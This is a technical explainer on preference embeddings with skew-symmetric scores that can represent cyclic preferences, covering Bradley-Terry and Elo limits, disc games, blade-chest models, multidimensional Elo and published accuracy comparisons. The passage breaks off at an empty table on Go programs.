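# Preference embeddings with skew-symmetric scores for representing cyclic preferences

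## Cycles in pairwise comparisons and the score that can represent them

A preference embedding is a vector, a short list of numbers, that a statistical model assigns to each item being compared. The items may be chess players, game-playing programs, products, or a language model's responses to one prompt. To predict which of two items wins, the model combines their vectors into a single score. In the models covered here, the score is skew-symmetric, meaning it changes sign when the two items trade places. Unlike a list of ratings, these models can represent cyclic preferences, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

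The data are pairwise comparisons. Each record holds two items and the winner, where "winning" may mean checkmate, a purchase or the approval of a judge. Enough records give an estimate of P(i, j), the probability that item i beats item j. The score is the log-odds of that probability:

s(i, j) = ln [ P(i, j) / (1 − P(i, j)) ]

The logistic function, P = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), turns scores back into probabilities. A score of 0 means an even contest, a score of 1 means a win probability of about 0.73, and a score of 2 means about 0.88. If there are no draws and the order in which a judge sees the two items makes no difference, P(i, j) and P(j, i) add up to 1, so s(j, i) = −s(i, j). This skew-symmetry comes from the format of the data and assumes little about taste or skill.

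Pairwise comparisons from a group can form a cycle even when each person ranks the options consistently, an effect Condorcet described in 1785. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) gives an example in which 100 delegates each rank four budget proposals. Of these delegates, 70 prefer A to B, 55 prefer B to C, and 55 prefer C to A. Repeatedly asking a randomly chosen delegate about one pair will therefore produce cyclic data.

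A single person can get there too, by weighing several criteria. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn recounts an experiment of 1954 in which May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off; the second intelligent, very good looking and poor; the third fairly intelligent, good looking and rich. The first beats the second on intelligence and wealth, the second beats the third on intelligence and looks, and the third beats the first on looks and wealth. A student who goes by the majority of criteria ends up in a cycle. (How often real data sets contain cycles is a separate, empirical matter.)

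### Why ratings cannot cycle

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the standard model for such data in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each item one number, r_i, and takes the score to be a difference:

s(i, j) = r_i − r_j

The Elo system for rating chess players uses the same formula. It estimates the ratings by updating them after each game, raising the winner's and lowering the loser's in proportion to how surprising the result was (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018, *Re-evaluating Evaluation*).

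Scores of this kind cannot represent a cycle, because they sum to zero around any three items: (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0. In a cycle, all three scores would have to be positive, so their sum could not be zero. The delegates' three majorities correspond to scores of 0.85, 0.20 and 0.20, which sum to 1.25, so no choice of ratings reproduces them. The same argument applies to cycles of any length.

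Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Of the six possible rankings of these three items, ABC, BCA and CAB each agree with two of the three comparisons, and the other three rankings each agree with one. If the three pairs appear equally often, a model with one number per item can therefore correctly predict at most two thirds of the winners.

Elo ratings fitted to win probabilities can fail to predict the winner of any pair in a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the ratings settle where each item's predicted win probabilities have the same total as its observed ones. In rock-paper-scissors, each item always beats one of the others and always loses to the other, so its observed total is 1. All three items therefore get equal ratings, and the model predicts a win probability of 1/2 for every pair.

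Giving each item a vector is not enough to represent cycles. Suppose a model rates chess players on openings, endgames and stamina, and weights the three the same way for every player. As Balduzzi and colleagues point out, the weighted sum is again one number per player, so the model is equivalent to Bradley-Terry. The ordinary inner product of two vectors fails for a different reason. Its value is the same whichever item comes first, so it can measure how similar two items are but not which one is preferred.

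### The score of one plane

Two coordinates per item are enough if the formula for combining them changes sign on a swap. Let item i have the embedding (a_i, b_i). Then

s(i, j) = a_i b_j − b_i a_j

Exchanging i and j gives a_j b_i − b_j a_i, which is minus the original. Geometrically, the score is the area of the parallelogram that the two vectors span, with a plus sign if the shorter turn from i to j is counterclockwise and a minus sign if it is clockwise. With L_i for the length of item i's vector and θ_i for its angle, counterclockwise from the first axis, the same score reads

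s(i, j) = L_i L_j sin(θ_j − θ_i)

In *Principal Trade-off Analysis*, Strang, Sewell and colleagues (2022) call a contest with this score a disc game. Item i beats every item that lies less than a half turn counterclockwise from it. For vectors of fixed length, the advantage is greatest at a quarter turn, then shrinks to zero at a half turn, where the two items tie. At a given angle, longer vectors give a larger advantage. An item at the origin ties with every other item.

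Published formulas differ in sign. For instance, *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) gives the score of a plane as b_i a_j − a_i b_j. The winner is on the counterclockwise side under this convention and on the clockwise side with a_i b_j − b_i a_j. The two conventions are equivalent, since exchanging the two coordinates turns one into the other.

One plane is enough to represent rock-paper-scissors. The three moves lie on a circle of radius 1, with rock at 0 degrees, scissors at 120 and paper at 240, so their coordinates are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866).

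- Rock against scissors: 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866.
- Scissors against paper: (−0.5) × (−0.866) − 0.866 × (−0.5) = 0.866.
- Paper against rock: (−0.5) × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866.

Each step is a turn of 120 degrees, the sine of which is 0.866. The logistic function turns a score of 0.866 into a win probability of about 0.70. In the real game the winner is certain. No finite score gives a probability of exactly 1, but longer vectors come close. At length 2.3, the score is about 4.6 and the win probability is 0.99.

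The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which item i has the embedding (r_i, 1), so the score is r_i × 1 − 1 × r_j = r_i − r_j. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the General Preference Model for language-model responses, makes the same observation with an arbitrary constant in place of the 1, which only rescales the scores. In the picture, all the items lie on a horizontal line above the origin. No two of them are as much as half a turn apart, so the preferences cannot form a cycle.

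More generally, whenever all the second coordinates are positive, the score equals b_i b_j (a_i/b_i − a_j/b_j), and sorting the items by the ratio a/b gives a ranking that agrees with every comparison. The scores are also exact differences of ratings if the second coordinates are all equal, but generally not if they vary. A cycle can occur only if the vectors lie on all sides of the origin.

Because the scores depend only on areas, many embeddings give the same scores. Rotating every vector by the same angle leaves the scores unchanged, as does doubling every first coordinate and halving every second one. The coordinates therefore have no meaning by themselves unless a further rule fixes them. The embeddings of n items in one plane have 2n coordinates, but a formula in *GL-LowPopArt* (2025), a paper on estimating low-rank matrices, implies that their scores have only 2n − 3 free parameters.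 For 100 items, that is 197 parameters, compared with 99 for Bradley-Terry, where adding a constant to every rating changes no score, and 4,950 for a full table with a separate score for every pair.

### Sums of planes

One plane cannot represent every pattern of scores, but several can if the model adds up their contributions. A simple proof gives each item its own plane. In item i's plane, the first coordinate is 1 for i and 0 for every other item, and the second coordinate of each item j is half the score s(i, j). For any pair i and j, the planes of i and j each contribute half of s(i, j), and all other planes contribute nothing. Zhang and colleagues use essentially this construction in one of their proofs. It amounts to a lookup table, so the existence of an embedding that reproduces the data is not evidence of structure in them, and the interesting question is how few planes suffice.

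Linear algebra answers it exactly. Write the scores as a matrix S whose entry in row i and column j is s(i, j). Such a matrix is skew-symmetric, which means that flipping it across its diagonal changes every sign. Its rank, the number of independent rows, is always even, and its nonzero eigenvalues come in pairs +iλ and −iλ, where i is here the square root of −1 and λ a positive number. Balduzzi and colleagues use the normal form of these matrices, the real Schur decomposition:

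S = Q Λ Qᵀ

The columns of Q are perpendicular and have length 1. The matrix Λ is zero except for two-by-two blocks along its diagonal, with the rows (0, λ) and (−λ, 0), one block for each pair of eigenvalues. Multiplied out, each block is the score of one plane with weight λ, and the two columns of Q that belong to the block hold the coordinates of all the items:

s(i, j) = λ₁ (a_i1 b_j1 − b_i1 a_j1) + λ₂ (a_i2 b_j2 − b_i2 a_j2) + …

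Multiplying a plane's coordinates by √λ builds its weight λ into them, so the score needs no separate weight. The number of planes is half the rank of the score matrix, so n items need at most n/2 planes, rounded down.

For rock-paper-scissors at radius 1, the eigenvalues are +1.5i, −1.5i and 0, so the scores need only one plane, with weight 1.5. One plane can reproduce any scores among three items, because a three-by-three skew-symmetric matrix has rank at most 2. With four items, one plane may not be enough. The log-odds for all four budget proposals form a matrix of rank 4 and need two planes, even though they come from a single table of votes.

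Noise in real tables of scores usually raises the rank to its maximum, but the normal form still provides a good low-rank approximation. Strang and colleagues order the planes by λ and keep the few with the largest values. By a standard theorem, no other matrix of the same rank is closer to the original in total squared error. They present the method as a counterpart of principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in a cloud of data, with planes in place of single directions. In statistics, *Visualization for departures from symmetry with the power-divergence-type measure* (2024) uses the same decomposition, taken from Gower (1977), to plot asymmetries in tables of counts. Game theorists have also extended it beyond finite tables. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) represents symmetric two-player zero-sum games as sums of disc games, exactly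 or to a close approximation.

Complex numbers give a more compact way of writing all this. Treat a plane's coordinates as one complex number, z = a + ib. Multiplying the conjugate of item i's number by item j's number gives

(a_i − i b_i)(a_j + i b_j) = (a_i a_j + b_i b_j) + i (a_i b_j − b_i a_j)

Here i is the imaginary unit, except as a subscript, where it labels the item. An embedding of 2k real dimensions can be written as a list of k complex numbers. The real part of two items' complex inner product is their ordinary inner product, which stays the same when the items are swapped, and the imaginary part is the score. In this notation, the angle between two items decides which one wins, and a cycle is a set of angles that runs all the way round the circle. Zhang and colleagues also give this reading, though the formula in their example has the opposite sign.

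### Transitive and cyclic components

Most comparison data mix a ranking with cycles. The usual way to measure how much of each they contain is to split the score matrix into a transitive component and a cyclic one. For each item i, let m_i be the average of its row in the score matrix, including the 0 against itself. The transitive component has entries m_i − m_j. The cyclic component is the remainder, and each of its rows averages to zero.

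*Hodge theory* is the mathematical name for this kind of split. It originally separated a flow into a part that runs downhill and a part that circulates. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) applied it to rankings, where the circulating part consists of cycles within triangles and cycles around longer loops that no triangles fill. If the data cover every pair, only the downhill part and the cycles within triangles remain.

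If three items have scores s(A, B) = 2, s(B, C) = 2 and s(A, C) = 1, the row of A is 0, 2, 1, with an average of 1. The row of B is −2, 0, 2, with an average of 0, and the row of C is −1, −2, 0, with an average of −1.

| Pair | Score | Transitive component | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B against C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C against A | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The last column is a perfect cycle of strength 1, although the data contain no cycle. A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, so the ranking ABC agrees with every comparison. The scores are transitive but not additive, because A beats C by only 1 rather than by 4, the sum of the two steps. Balduzzi and colleagues state the general condition that ratings reproduce the probabilities exactly if and only if the scores around every triple of items add up to zero. In this example they add up to 3, and the cyclic component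 spreads that 3 evenly over the three pairs.

The name "cyclic component" can therefore mislead. A large cyclic component proves that Bradley-Terry is the wrong model for the scores, but not that anyone's preferences form a cycle. In the example, it accounts for a third of the total squared score (3 out of 9). If all pairs meet equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry ratings are 1, 0 and −1, the same as the row averages, though the two do not coincide in general. These ratings give A a 0.73 chance of beating B and a 0.88 chance of beating C, but the correct values are the reverse. A single plane reproduces all three scores, with A at (1, 0), B at (2, 2) and C at (0, 1), all within a quarter turn. A skew-symmetric model can therefore predict better than Bradley-Terry on data without cycles, so a gain in accuracy is weak evidence that cycles exist.

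The split also depends on which items are in the pool. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that copies of a weak opponent can inflate the rating of an agent that beats it. With the same three items, adding four more copies of C, which tie with one another, raises the row average of B to 1.14 while that of A stays at 1. B then has the higher rating, although A still beats B with a probability of 0.88.

Ratings from incomplete schedules have a related problem. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, prove that whenever the scores are not additive, the ratings Elo settles on depend on who plays whom. Their proof uses schedules with no closed loops, where the ratings can fit the win probabilities of every pair that plays. Suppose A plays both B and C, but B and C never meet. If Elo puts A two points above B and one point above C on the log-odds scale,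 it rates C one point above B, even though B would win 88% of direct matches against C. With additive scores, every connected schedule leads to the same ratings in the long run, which is much of what makes ratings useful.

Hamilton and colleagues also report that, for n items, the transitive component has n − 1 free parameters and the cyclic component has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2. For 100 items, that is 99 and 4,851. Ratings can therefore represent only a small fraction of the theoretically possible patterns. A model would need data on nearly every pair to learn the whole cyclic component, which is the practical reason for keeping only a few planes.

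### Fishburn's bilinear utility

Economists used the same form long before anyone learned embeddings from data. In *Nontransitive measurable utility* (1982) and other papers of the early 1980s, Fishburn developed a theory of choice between lotteries p and q in which a function φ(p, q) replaces the separate utilities of p and q. The function is skew-symmetric and linear in each lottery, and a person prefers p to q exactly when φ(p, q) is positive, so preferences can cycle. Fishburn credits Kreweras with first describing this representation in 1961.

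Brandl and Brandt explain that, for lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, a skew-symmetric matrix with one entry for each pair of outcomes determines φ. The independence axiom of expected utility requires that mixing both lotteries with the same third one never changes the choice. If preferences are also transitive and satisfy this axiom, φ(p, q) reduces to u(p) − u(q), the counterpart of Bradley-Terry. If they are transitive but violate independence, people rank lotteries by the ratio of utility to weight, just as items in one plane with positive second coordinates are ranked by a/b.

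Umer and colleagues trace the General Preference Model back to this theory. The two use the same formula but different kinds of vectors. Fishburn's vectors are the probabilities in a lottery, which the chooser knows beforehand, and only the sign of φ affects the choice. An embedding model has to learn its vectors from the comparisons, and it treats the score as log-odds, so the size matters as well as the sign.

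## The blade-chest model of matches and choices

In *Modeling Intransitivity in Matchup and Comparison Data* (2016), Shuo Chen and Thorsten Joachims presented a model that learns such vectors from records of wins and losses. They call the items players, whether they are athletes, video-game characters or candidates in an election. Each player has two vectors of d coordinates, a "blade" for its attack and a "chest" for its weak spot. A player tends to win if its blade is close to the opponent's chest and the opponent's blade is far from its own chest.

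An earlier model, by Causeur and Husson in 2005, placed each player at a point in the plane and used the distance between two points as the size of the score. A distance has no sign, so they took the sign, which indicates the favorite, from which player had won most of the matches between the two. The model therefore cannot predict a favorite for two players who have never met. In the blade-chest model, the vectors determine both the size and the sign.

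The model comes in two versions. The distance version follows the picture literally:

s(i, j) = |blade_j − chest_i|² − |blade_i − chest_j|² + r_i − r_j

The inner version uses inner products, which are large when two vectors are long and point the same way:

s(i, j) = blade_i · chest_j − blade_j · chest_i + r_i − r_j

The strengths r_i are optional. With them, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry when all blades and chests are zero.

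The distance version can represent rock-paper-scissors by placing the three chests at the corners of an equilateral triangle and each move's blade on the chest of the move it beats. Rock's blade is then at distance zero from scissors' chest, while scissors' blade, which is on paper's chest, is one side length from rock's chest. The score of rock against scissors is therefore the square of the side length, and the other two winning matchups have the same score. A side length of 2.15 gives a score of about 4.6 and a win probability of 0.99. The inner version needs only one coordinate per vector, and the circle from the previous section works unchanged, with each point's first coordinate as the blade and its second as the chest.

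### One plane per coordinate pair

Without the strengths, the inner version is a sum of planes. Writing out the inner products coordinate by coordinate gives

s(i, j) = (blade_i1 chest_j1 − blade_j1 chest_i1) + … + (blade_id chest_jd − blade_jd chest_id)

Each bracket is the score of one plane, with a blade coordinate as a and the matching chest coordinate as b. A blade and a chest with d coordinates each therefore form a 2d-dimensional embedding with d planes. The strengths add one more plane, in which player i has the coordinates (r_i, 1).

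The distance version is closely related. Expanding its squares gives

|blade_j − chest_i|² − |blade_i − chest_j|² = 2 (blade_i · chest_j − blade_j · chest_i) + u_i − u_j

where u_i = |chest_i|² − |blade_i|². The distance score is thus twice the inner score plus a difference of built-in strengths. If both versions have free strengths r_i, they can represent exactly the same scores with the same d. They may still predict differently after training, since the search for good vectors takes another path and penalties on large vectors affect the scores differently.

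In the inner version, replacing each player's blade with their chest, and their chest with minus their original blade, leaves every score unchanged. The names "blade" and "chest" should therefore not be taken too literally, and a fitted blade does not measure attacking skill.

### Any table of probabilities

Chen and Joachims prove that, with enough coordinates, the model can represent any set of pairwise win probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, the range that finite scores allow. In the inner version, n coordinates are enough for n players. The construction is a version of the lookup table in the previous section. The chest of player i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and its blade is half of row i of the score matrix. Half as many coordinates suffice with a better choice of vectors.

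The same construction works for the distance version without strengths after two changes. The first halves the length of the blades to cancel the factor 2. The second uses two spare coordinates, one that is zero in every chest and one that is zero in every blade, to remove the unwanted u_i. These coordinates add nothing to the product of any blade and chest, so their remaining values can be chosen to give each player a blade and a chest of equal length, which makes u_i = 0.

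A model this flexible can also fit noise in its training data, so its value for prediction depends on how well it performs with far fewer coordinates or with penalties that constrain the vectors.

### Training

Training looks for the vectors and strengths under which the recorded results are most probable. Let n(i, j) be the number of times i beat j. The quantity to maximize is

Σ n(i, j) ln P(i, j) − λ R

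where the sum runs over all ordered pairs, R is a penalty and λ sets its weight. Starting from initial vectors, the program repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that increases this quantity.

The software that Chen released can penalise either the size of the blade and chest vectors or, by default, the distance between each player's blade and chest. Either penalty pulls the model towards Bradley-Terry, because both formulas give zero apart from the strengths when every player's blade and chest coincide. The software can also run Bradley-Terry itself, with d = 0 and strengths included. By default, it uses two coordinates per vector and randomly splits the records into 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. The validation records are used to choose d and λ, and the test records to measure accuracy, the share of matches whose winner the model predicts correctly.

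*Predicting Matchups and Preferences in Context* (Chen and Joachims, 2016) replaces the stored vectors with a neural network that computes them from features of the player and the game. Safonov and Vatolin combine this idea with the distance formula in *Learning Flexible Generalization in Video Quality Assessment* (2026). They collected about 250,000 votes on which of two compressed videos looked better, from people using more than 300 different Android devices. Two networks turn each video's single quality number, along with screen size, resolution, brightness, ambient light and display type, into a chest and a blade. The fitted quality numbers correlate at about 0.88 with Bradley-Terry ratings. They use the second vector to let viewing conditions affect the comparison, and their argument doesn't involve cycles.

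### One vector and a shared matrix

Duan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity*, object that the blade-chest model separates attack and defense into two spaces arbitrarily. They give each player one vector x_i and let the data determine how its coordinates interact:

s(i, j) = x_iᵀ Σ x_j + x_iᵀ Γ x_i − x_jᵀ Γ x_j

All players share the matrices Σ and Γ. The first term describes the interaction of the two players, and the other two describe their individual strengths. The score changes sign when the players are swapped only if Σ is skew-symmetric. Enforcing this during training would be awkward, so Duan and colleagues train an unrestricted matrix Σ′ and set Σ = Σ′ − Σ′ᵀ, which is skew-symmetric for any Σ′.

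The inner version without strengths is the special case in which x_i is the blade followed by the chest, Γ is zero, and Σ pairs each blade coordinate with the matching chest coordinate. By the expansion above, the distance version is also a special case, with twice that Σ and a Γ that gives the squared length of the chest minus that of the blade.

With the strengths r_i included, the inner version of blade-chest can represent everything that Duan and colleagues' model can. They conclude that their model is more expressive, but they compare it with blade-chest formulas that leave out the strengths. By the normal form in the previous section, a change of coordinates splits any skew-symmetric Σ into separate planes, at most half as many as x_i has coordinates. The terms in Γ amount to one player's number minus the other's, which free strengths can match. A learned Σ may still make training easier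 or harder.

### A low-rank relation matrix

Gu, Duan and Kashima, in *An Intransitivity Model for Matchup and Pairwise Comparison*, drop the two vectors from the formula. They collect all the products blade_i · chest_j in one matrix Y, so that

s(i, j) = r_i − r_j + Y_ij − Y_ji

If blades and chests have D coordinates, Y has rank at most D. This rank limits how complicated the cycles can be. At rank 0 the model is Bradley-Terry, at rank 1 it can represent rock-paper-scissors, and with no limit on the rank it can represent any scores.

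In practice, Gu and colleagues compute Y_ij with a neural network that takes the embeddings of i and j, in that order, as input. They run the network once for each order and use the difference of the two outputs as the score, so swapping i and j changes its sign. The network needs nonlinear layers to represent cycles. With a single linear layer, a case the paper also describes, the score reduces to a weighted sum of the coordinates of x_i − x_j, which is the Bradley-Terry model. With nonlinear layers, however, the size of the embeddings no longer fixes the rank of Y, so the fitted model only loosely matches the low-rank model in the derivation.

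### Accuracy against Bradley-Terry

Chen and Joachims compared their model with Bradley-Terry and simpler baselines on sports, video games, elections and peer grading. They found substantial departures from a ranking in several of these tasks, especially online video games. Makhijani and Ugander (2018) read the experiments less favorably in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*. They say the model improves only modestly on Bradley-Terry with a few coordinates, and does well only when d grows in proportion to the number of players.

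Professional tennis seems to have little cyclic structure for the extra vectors to capture. In *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, Lee and Chen (2026) fitted skew-symmetric scores by another method, which did slightly worse than Bradley-Terry on men's matches but clearly better on the strategy game StarCraft II. They suggest that opponents quickly exploit a tennis professional's weaknesses, so only all-round players reach the top, whereas StarCraft players can choose units that counter their opponent's.

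Duan and colleagues compared the models on five data sets: two surveys of sushi preferences, ratings of jokes, an election, and matches between the 35 characters of the fighting game *Super Street Fighter IV*. Blade-chest beat Bradley-Terry by at most 0.09 percentage points, and the two tied at 53.29% on the Street Fighter data. The generalized model added at most another 0.26 points. The reported margins were 0.2 to 0.8 points, so these differences are too small to show that either model improves on Bradley-Terry. Duan and colleagues left out film ratings and the game *Dota* because the records covered too few of the pairs.

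They make a fair point that small gains in accuracy can hide real cycles. In their constructed example, five players meet in eight pairings, and a model that ranks the players picks the wrong favorite in two. Because those two pairings are rare, its accuracy is 64.6%, compared with 66.7% for a model that picks all eight favorites correctly. But such cycles also have little effect on most predictions.

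Gu and colleagues report larger gains. They compared five models on 11 data sets, averaging over three random splits. The table gives the accuracy in percent on eight of the data sets. "Neural" is the inner formula with a network that computes the vectors.

| Data set | Items | Bradley-Terry | Blade-chest, inner | Duan and colleagues | Neural blade-chest | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
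| Sushi A | 10 | 65.3 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Sushi B | 100 | 62.6 | 62.4 | 64.1 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| MovieLens films | 1,682 | 67.9 | 67.9 | 67.9 | 69.5 | 69.7 |
| Election A17 | 13 | 51.9 | 53.1 | 53.0 | 55.8 | 56.0 |
| Election A48 | 10 | 59.9 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Street Fighter | 35 | 50.8 | 51.8 | 53.6 | 55.1 | 55.0 |
| Dota | 757 | 63.3 | 64.3 | 64.2 | 64.7 | 64.9 |
| Pokémon | 800 | 81.6 | 85.0 | 81.9 | 89.4 | 89.5 |

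Gu and colleagues acknowledge that most of the improvement appears when a neural network replaces the stored vectors. The advantage of their relation matrix is its simpler design, since its results differ from those of neural blade-chest by less than a quarter of a point on every data set and are sometimes worse.

Some of the gains over Bradley-Terry are probably not due to cycles. On the 100 kinds of sushi, the neural models lead Bradley-Terry by 3 points. But Duan and colleagues got 65.8% from Bradley-Terry on a data set of the same name and size, which is higher than every figure in that row of the table. They trained on only a third of the records, while Gu and colleagues trained on half. The two Bradley-Terry results show a similar gap on the Street Fighter data, 53.3% against 50.8%. The splits differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the baseline in the table looks undertrained.

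The Sushi A results are another reason for caution. The dataset's 100,000 comparisons cover only 45 pairs, about 2,200 per pair, and contain no cycles. With this much data, a model that knows only which two items it is comparing can do little better than predict the majority choice for each pair. Duan and colleagues tried nearly this rule and got 65.5% accuracy, the same as Bradley-Terry. It is therefore hard to attribute the neural models' 66.3% to a better representation of preferences.

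The Pokémon result is the most convincing. The dataset's 50,000 fights can cover at most a sixth of the roughly 320,000 possible pairs, so a model has to generalize to pairs that are not in its training data. Ordinary blade-chest gains 3.4 points over Bradley-Terry, and the neural version gains 7.9. A plausible reason is that elemental types beat one another in cycles, as water beats fire, fire beats grass and grass beats water. Many creatures share a type, so a small number of coordinates could capture this pattern. The generalized model of Duan and colleagues can represent the same kind of cycle but gains only 0.3 points, so the way a model is trained matters a great deal.

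Makhijani and Ugander tested blade-chest with only three numbers per player: a blade coordinate, a chest coordinate and a strength. They compared it with their own majority model, which also has three numbers per player. In the majority model, two players compete on each number separately, with some random noise, and whoever wins at least two of the three contests wins the match. The typical error in the predicted probabilities was the same for both models on Street Fighter and similar on the elections, but it was a third lower for the majority model on the joke ratings. Blade-chest also predicted 142 cyclic triples of jokes, while the data contain 90. At this size, the skew-symmetric formula has no general advantage over other models that allow cycles.

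### No guarantee of the best fit

The Bradley-Terry log-likelihood is concave in the ratings, so an uphill search cannot get stuck on a lower peak. Makhijani and Ugander prove that no model with a vector per item can have this property and also represent cycles. To see why, suppose the logarithm of the win probability is concave in the two items' vectors taken together, and that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a probability above 1/2. The average of the pairs (A, B), (B, C) and (C, A) has the same vector, (A + B + C)/3, in both places. By concavity, the first item in this averaged pair must win with a probability above 1/2. But an item wins against a copy of itself with a probability of exactly 1/2, so such a cycle is impossible.

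Fitting blade and chest vectors may therefore lead to different solutions from different starting points. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Makhijani and Ugander repeated each fit five times and always reached nearly the same likelihood, but they used three numbers per player and at most 100 players. Their result is weak evidence about models with 50 or 100 coordinates per vector, which Gu and colleagues included in their search.

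Lee and Chen add that the model has far too many parameters, that it is slow to train, and that nobody has proved that training converges or bounded the error in the estimated probabilities. For the 35 characters in the Street Fighter data, representing every possible score matrix takes two vectors of 17 coordinates each per character, or 1,190 numbers in total, although there are only 595 pairs. Different vectors can then give identical scores, which doesn't harm predictions but makes the fitted vectors hard to compare between runs. Lee and Chen estimate the score matrix directly instead of fitting vectors, which makes the fitting problem convex.

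## Multidimensional Elo for game-playing programs

Chen and Joachims fit their vectors to a finished set of records. Elo instead updates ratings after each game, so it can rate players while results are still coming in. Balduzzi and colleagues, then at DeepMind, extended Elo to handle cycles and called the result multidimensional Elo, or mElo. Its prediction formula is the same as the inner version of blade-chest with strengths, but they derived it differently, by splitting the score matrix. They also supplied a rule for updating the vectors after every game.

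### One rating, updated after each game

Before a game between i and j, Elo predicts that i wins with probability p, the logistic function of r_i − r_j. Let y be 1 if i wins and 0 if i loses. After the game,

r_i ← r_i + η (y − p)

r_j ← r_j − η (y − p)

The step size η limits how far one game can move a rating. On the chess rating scale, about 174 points equal one unit of log-odds, and Arpad Elo used steps of 16 or 32 points. With a step of 16, the winner of an even game gains 8 points. A favorite with a 90% chance of winning gains 1.6 points for a win and loses 14.4 for a loss.

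The rule is a form of gradient descent. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of the actual result, its derivative with respect to the score is p − y. Each game therefore moves the two ratings a small step in the direction that reduces the loss.

With a fixed step, the ratings never stop changing, because even a correct prediction of 0.7 differs from each result by 0.3 or 0.7. But Hamilton and colleagues prove that for any fixed schedule connecting all the players, exactly one set of ratings, up to a shared constant, has an expected change of zero. This is true with or without cycles. The ratings drift towards that set, which depends on the schedule.

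Those ratings give the right probability for every pair exactly when the cyclic component is zero. Balduzzi and colleagues' equivalent condition is that the scores around every triple add up to zero. If they do, s(i, j) = s(i, k) − s(j, k) for every player k. Averaging over all k gives s(i, j) = m_i − m_j, where m_i and m_j are row averages, so using the row averages as ratings reproduces every score.

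### Adding planes to the rating

Multidimensional Elo keeps the rating and models what it leaves out. The derivation subtracts the transitive component from the matrix of log-odds and uses the normal form to split the cyclic remainder into planes. Keeping the k largest planes, with their weights built into the coordinates, gives

s(i, j) ≈ r_i − r_j + (a_i1 b_j1 − b_i1 a_j1) + … + (a_ik b_jk − b_ik a_jk)

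Each player has one rating and 2k coordinates. The version with one plane (k = 1) is called mElo₂, and the version with k = 0 is ordinary Elo.

Each row of the cyclic component averages to zero, so in each exact plane the coordinates sum to zero over all players. Without this constraint, the vectors can absorb part of a player's general strength, and r_i then no longer measures the player's average log-odds. For example, adding a constant c to everyone's second coordinate adds c (a_i − a_j) to the score, where a_i is player i's first coordinate. This term has the same form as a difference of ratings.

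Balduzzi and colleagues also require each coordinate to be perpendicular to the list of ratings. This is harder to justify because the true cyclic component need not have this property. With three players of unequal ratings, no plane with a nonzero contribution can satisfy both constraints, even though a three-player cycle needs exactly one plane. The paper says that the online updates enforce the constraints, but the code in its appendix has no step that does this.

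Taking out the rating first can also worsen the fit. A rating is equivalent to one plane, and k + 1 planes fitted to the whole matrix approximate it at least as closely as a rating plus k planes. Balduzzi and colleagues accept the worse fit because an average is easy to understand. Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of Elo*, decompose the whole matrix instead, because a rating fixed in advance can misorder the players in a game that has a consistent ranking.

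### One update with numbers

In use, mElo does not need the matrix. It applies the same gradient step to every number that enters the score. The ratings change as in Elo, with p now including the planes, and the coordinates of a plane change as follows, with the old values on the right:

a_i ← a_i + η (y − p) b_j

b_i ← b_i − η (y − p) a_j

a_j ← a_j − η (y − p) b_i

b_j ← b_j + η (y − p) a_i

With several planes, this rule applies to each plane separately, with the same error y − p for all of them. *Learning to Identify Top Elo Ratings* (Yan, Du and colleagues, 2022) gives these updates in full. The ratings may have a different step size from the vectors. In the code of Balduzzi and colleagues, the ratings' step size is 16 times the vectors'.

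Suppose A has rating 0 and vector (1, 0), and B has rating 1 and vector (1, 1). The rating difference is −1 and the plane contributes 1 × 1 − 0 × 1 = 1, so the score is 0 and the model gives A a win probability of p = 0.5. Suppose A then wins, so y = 1. If the step size η is 0.2 for every rating and vector component, η (y − p) is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of A and B | 0 and 1 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
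| Vector of A | (1, 0) | (1.1, −0.1) |
| Vector of B | (1, 1) | (1, 1.1) |
| Contribution of the plane | 1 | 1.31 |
| Score of A against B | 0 | 0.51 |
| Win probability of A | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The angle between the two vectors has grown from 45 to about 53 degrees. In general, the rule moves the winner's vector in the direction a quarter turn clockwise from the loser's, which is where the winner's advantage over the loser would be greatest.

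A win can also lower the winner's predicted chances against a third player, whereas in ordinary Elo it raises them against everyone. Suppose player C has the vector (−1, −1), directly opposite B's old position. When A beats B, the plane's contribution to A's score against C falls from −1 to −1.2, while A's rating rises by only 0.1, so A's total score against C falls by 0.1.

The vectors cannot all start at zero, because every product in the update would then be zero and they would never change. In *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) start each coordinate at a random value between 0 and 0.1.

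### The Go programs

Balduzzi and colleagues tested mElo₂ on published results among eight Go programs: seven variants of DeepMind's AlphaGo and the commercial program Zen. In *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018), Tuyls, Perolat and colleagues had already found that three of these programs formed a cycle, in which α_v beat α_p, α_p beat Zen, and Zen beat α_v. The AlphaGo variant α_v relies on a value network, which estimates who is winning, and α_p relies on a policy network, which proposes moves.

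| Pairing | Observed win rate of the first program | Elo | mElo₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
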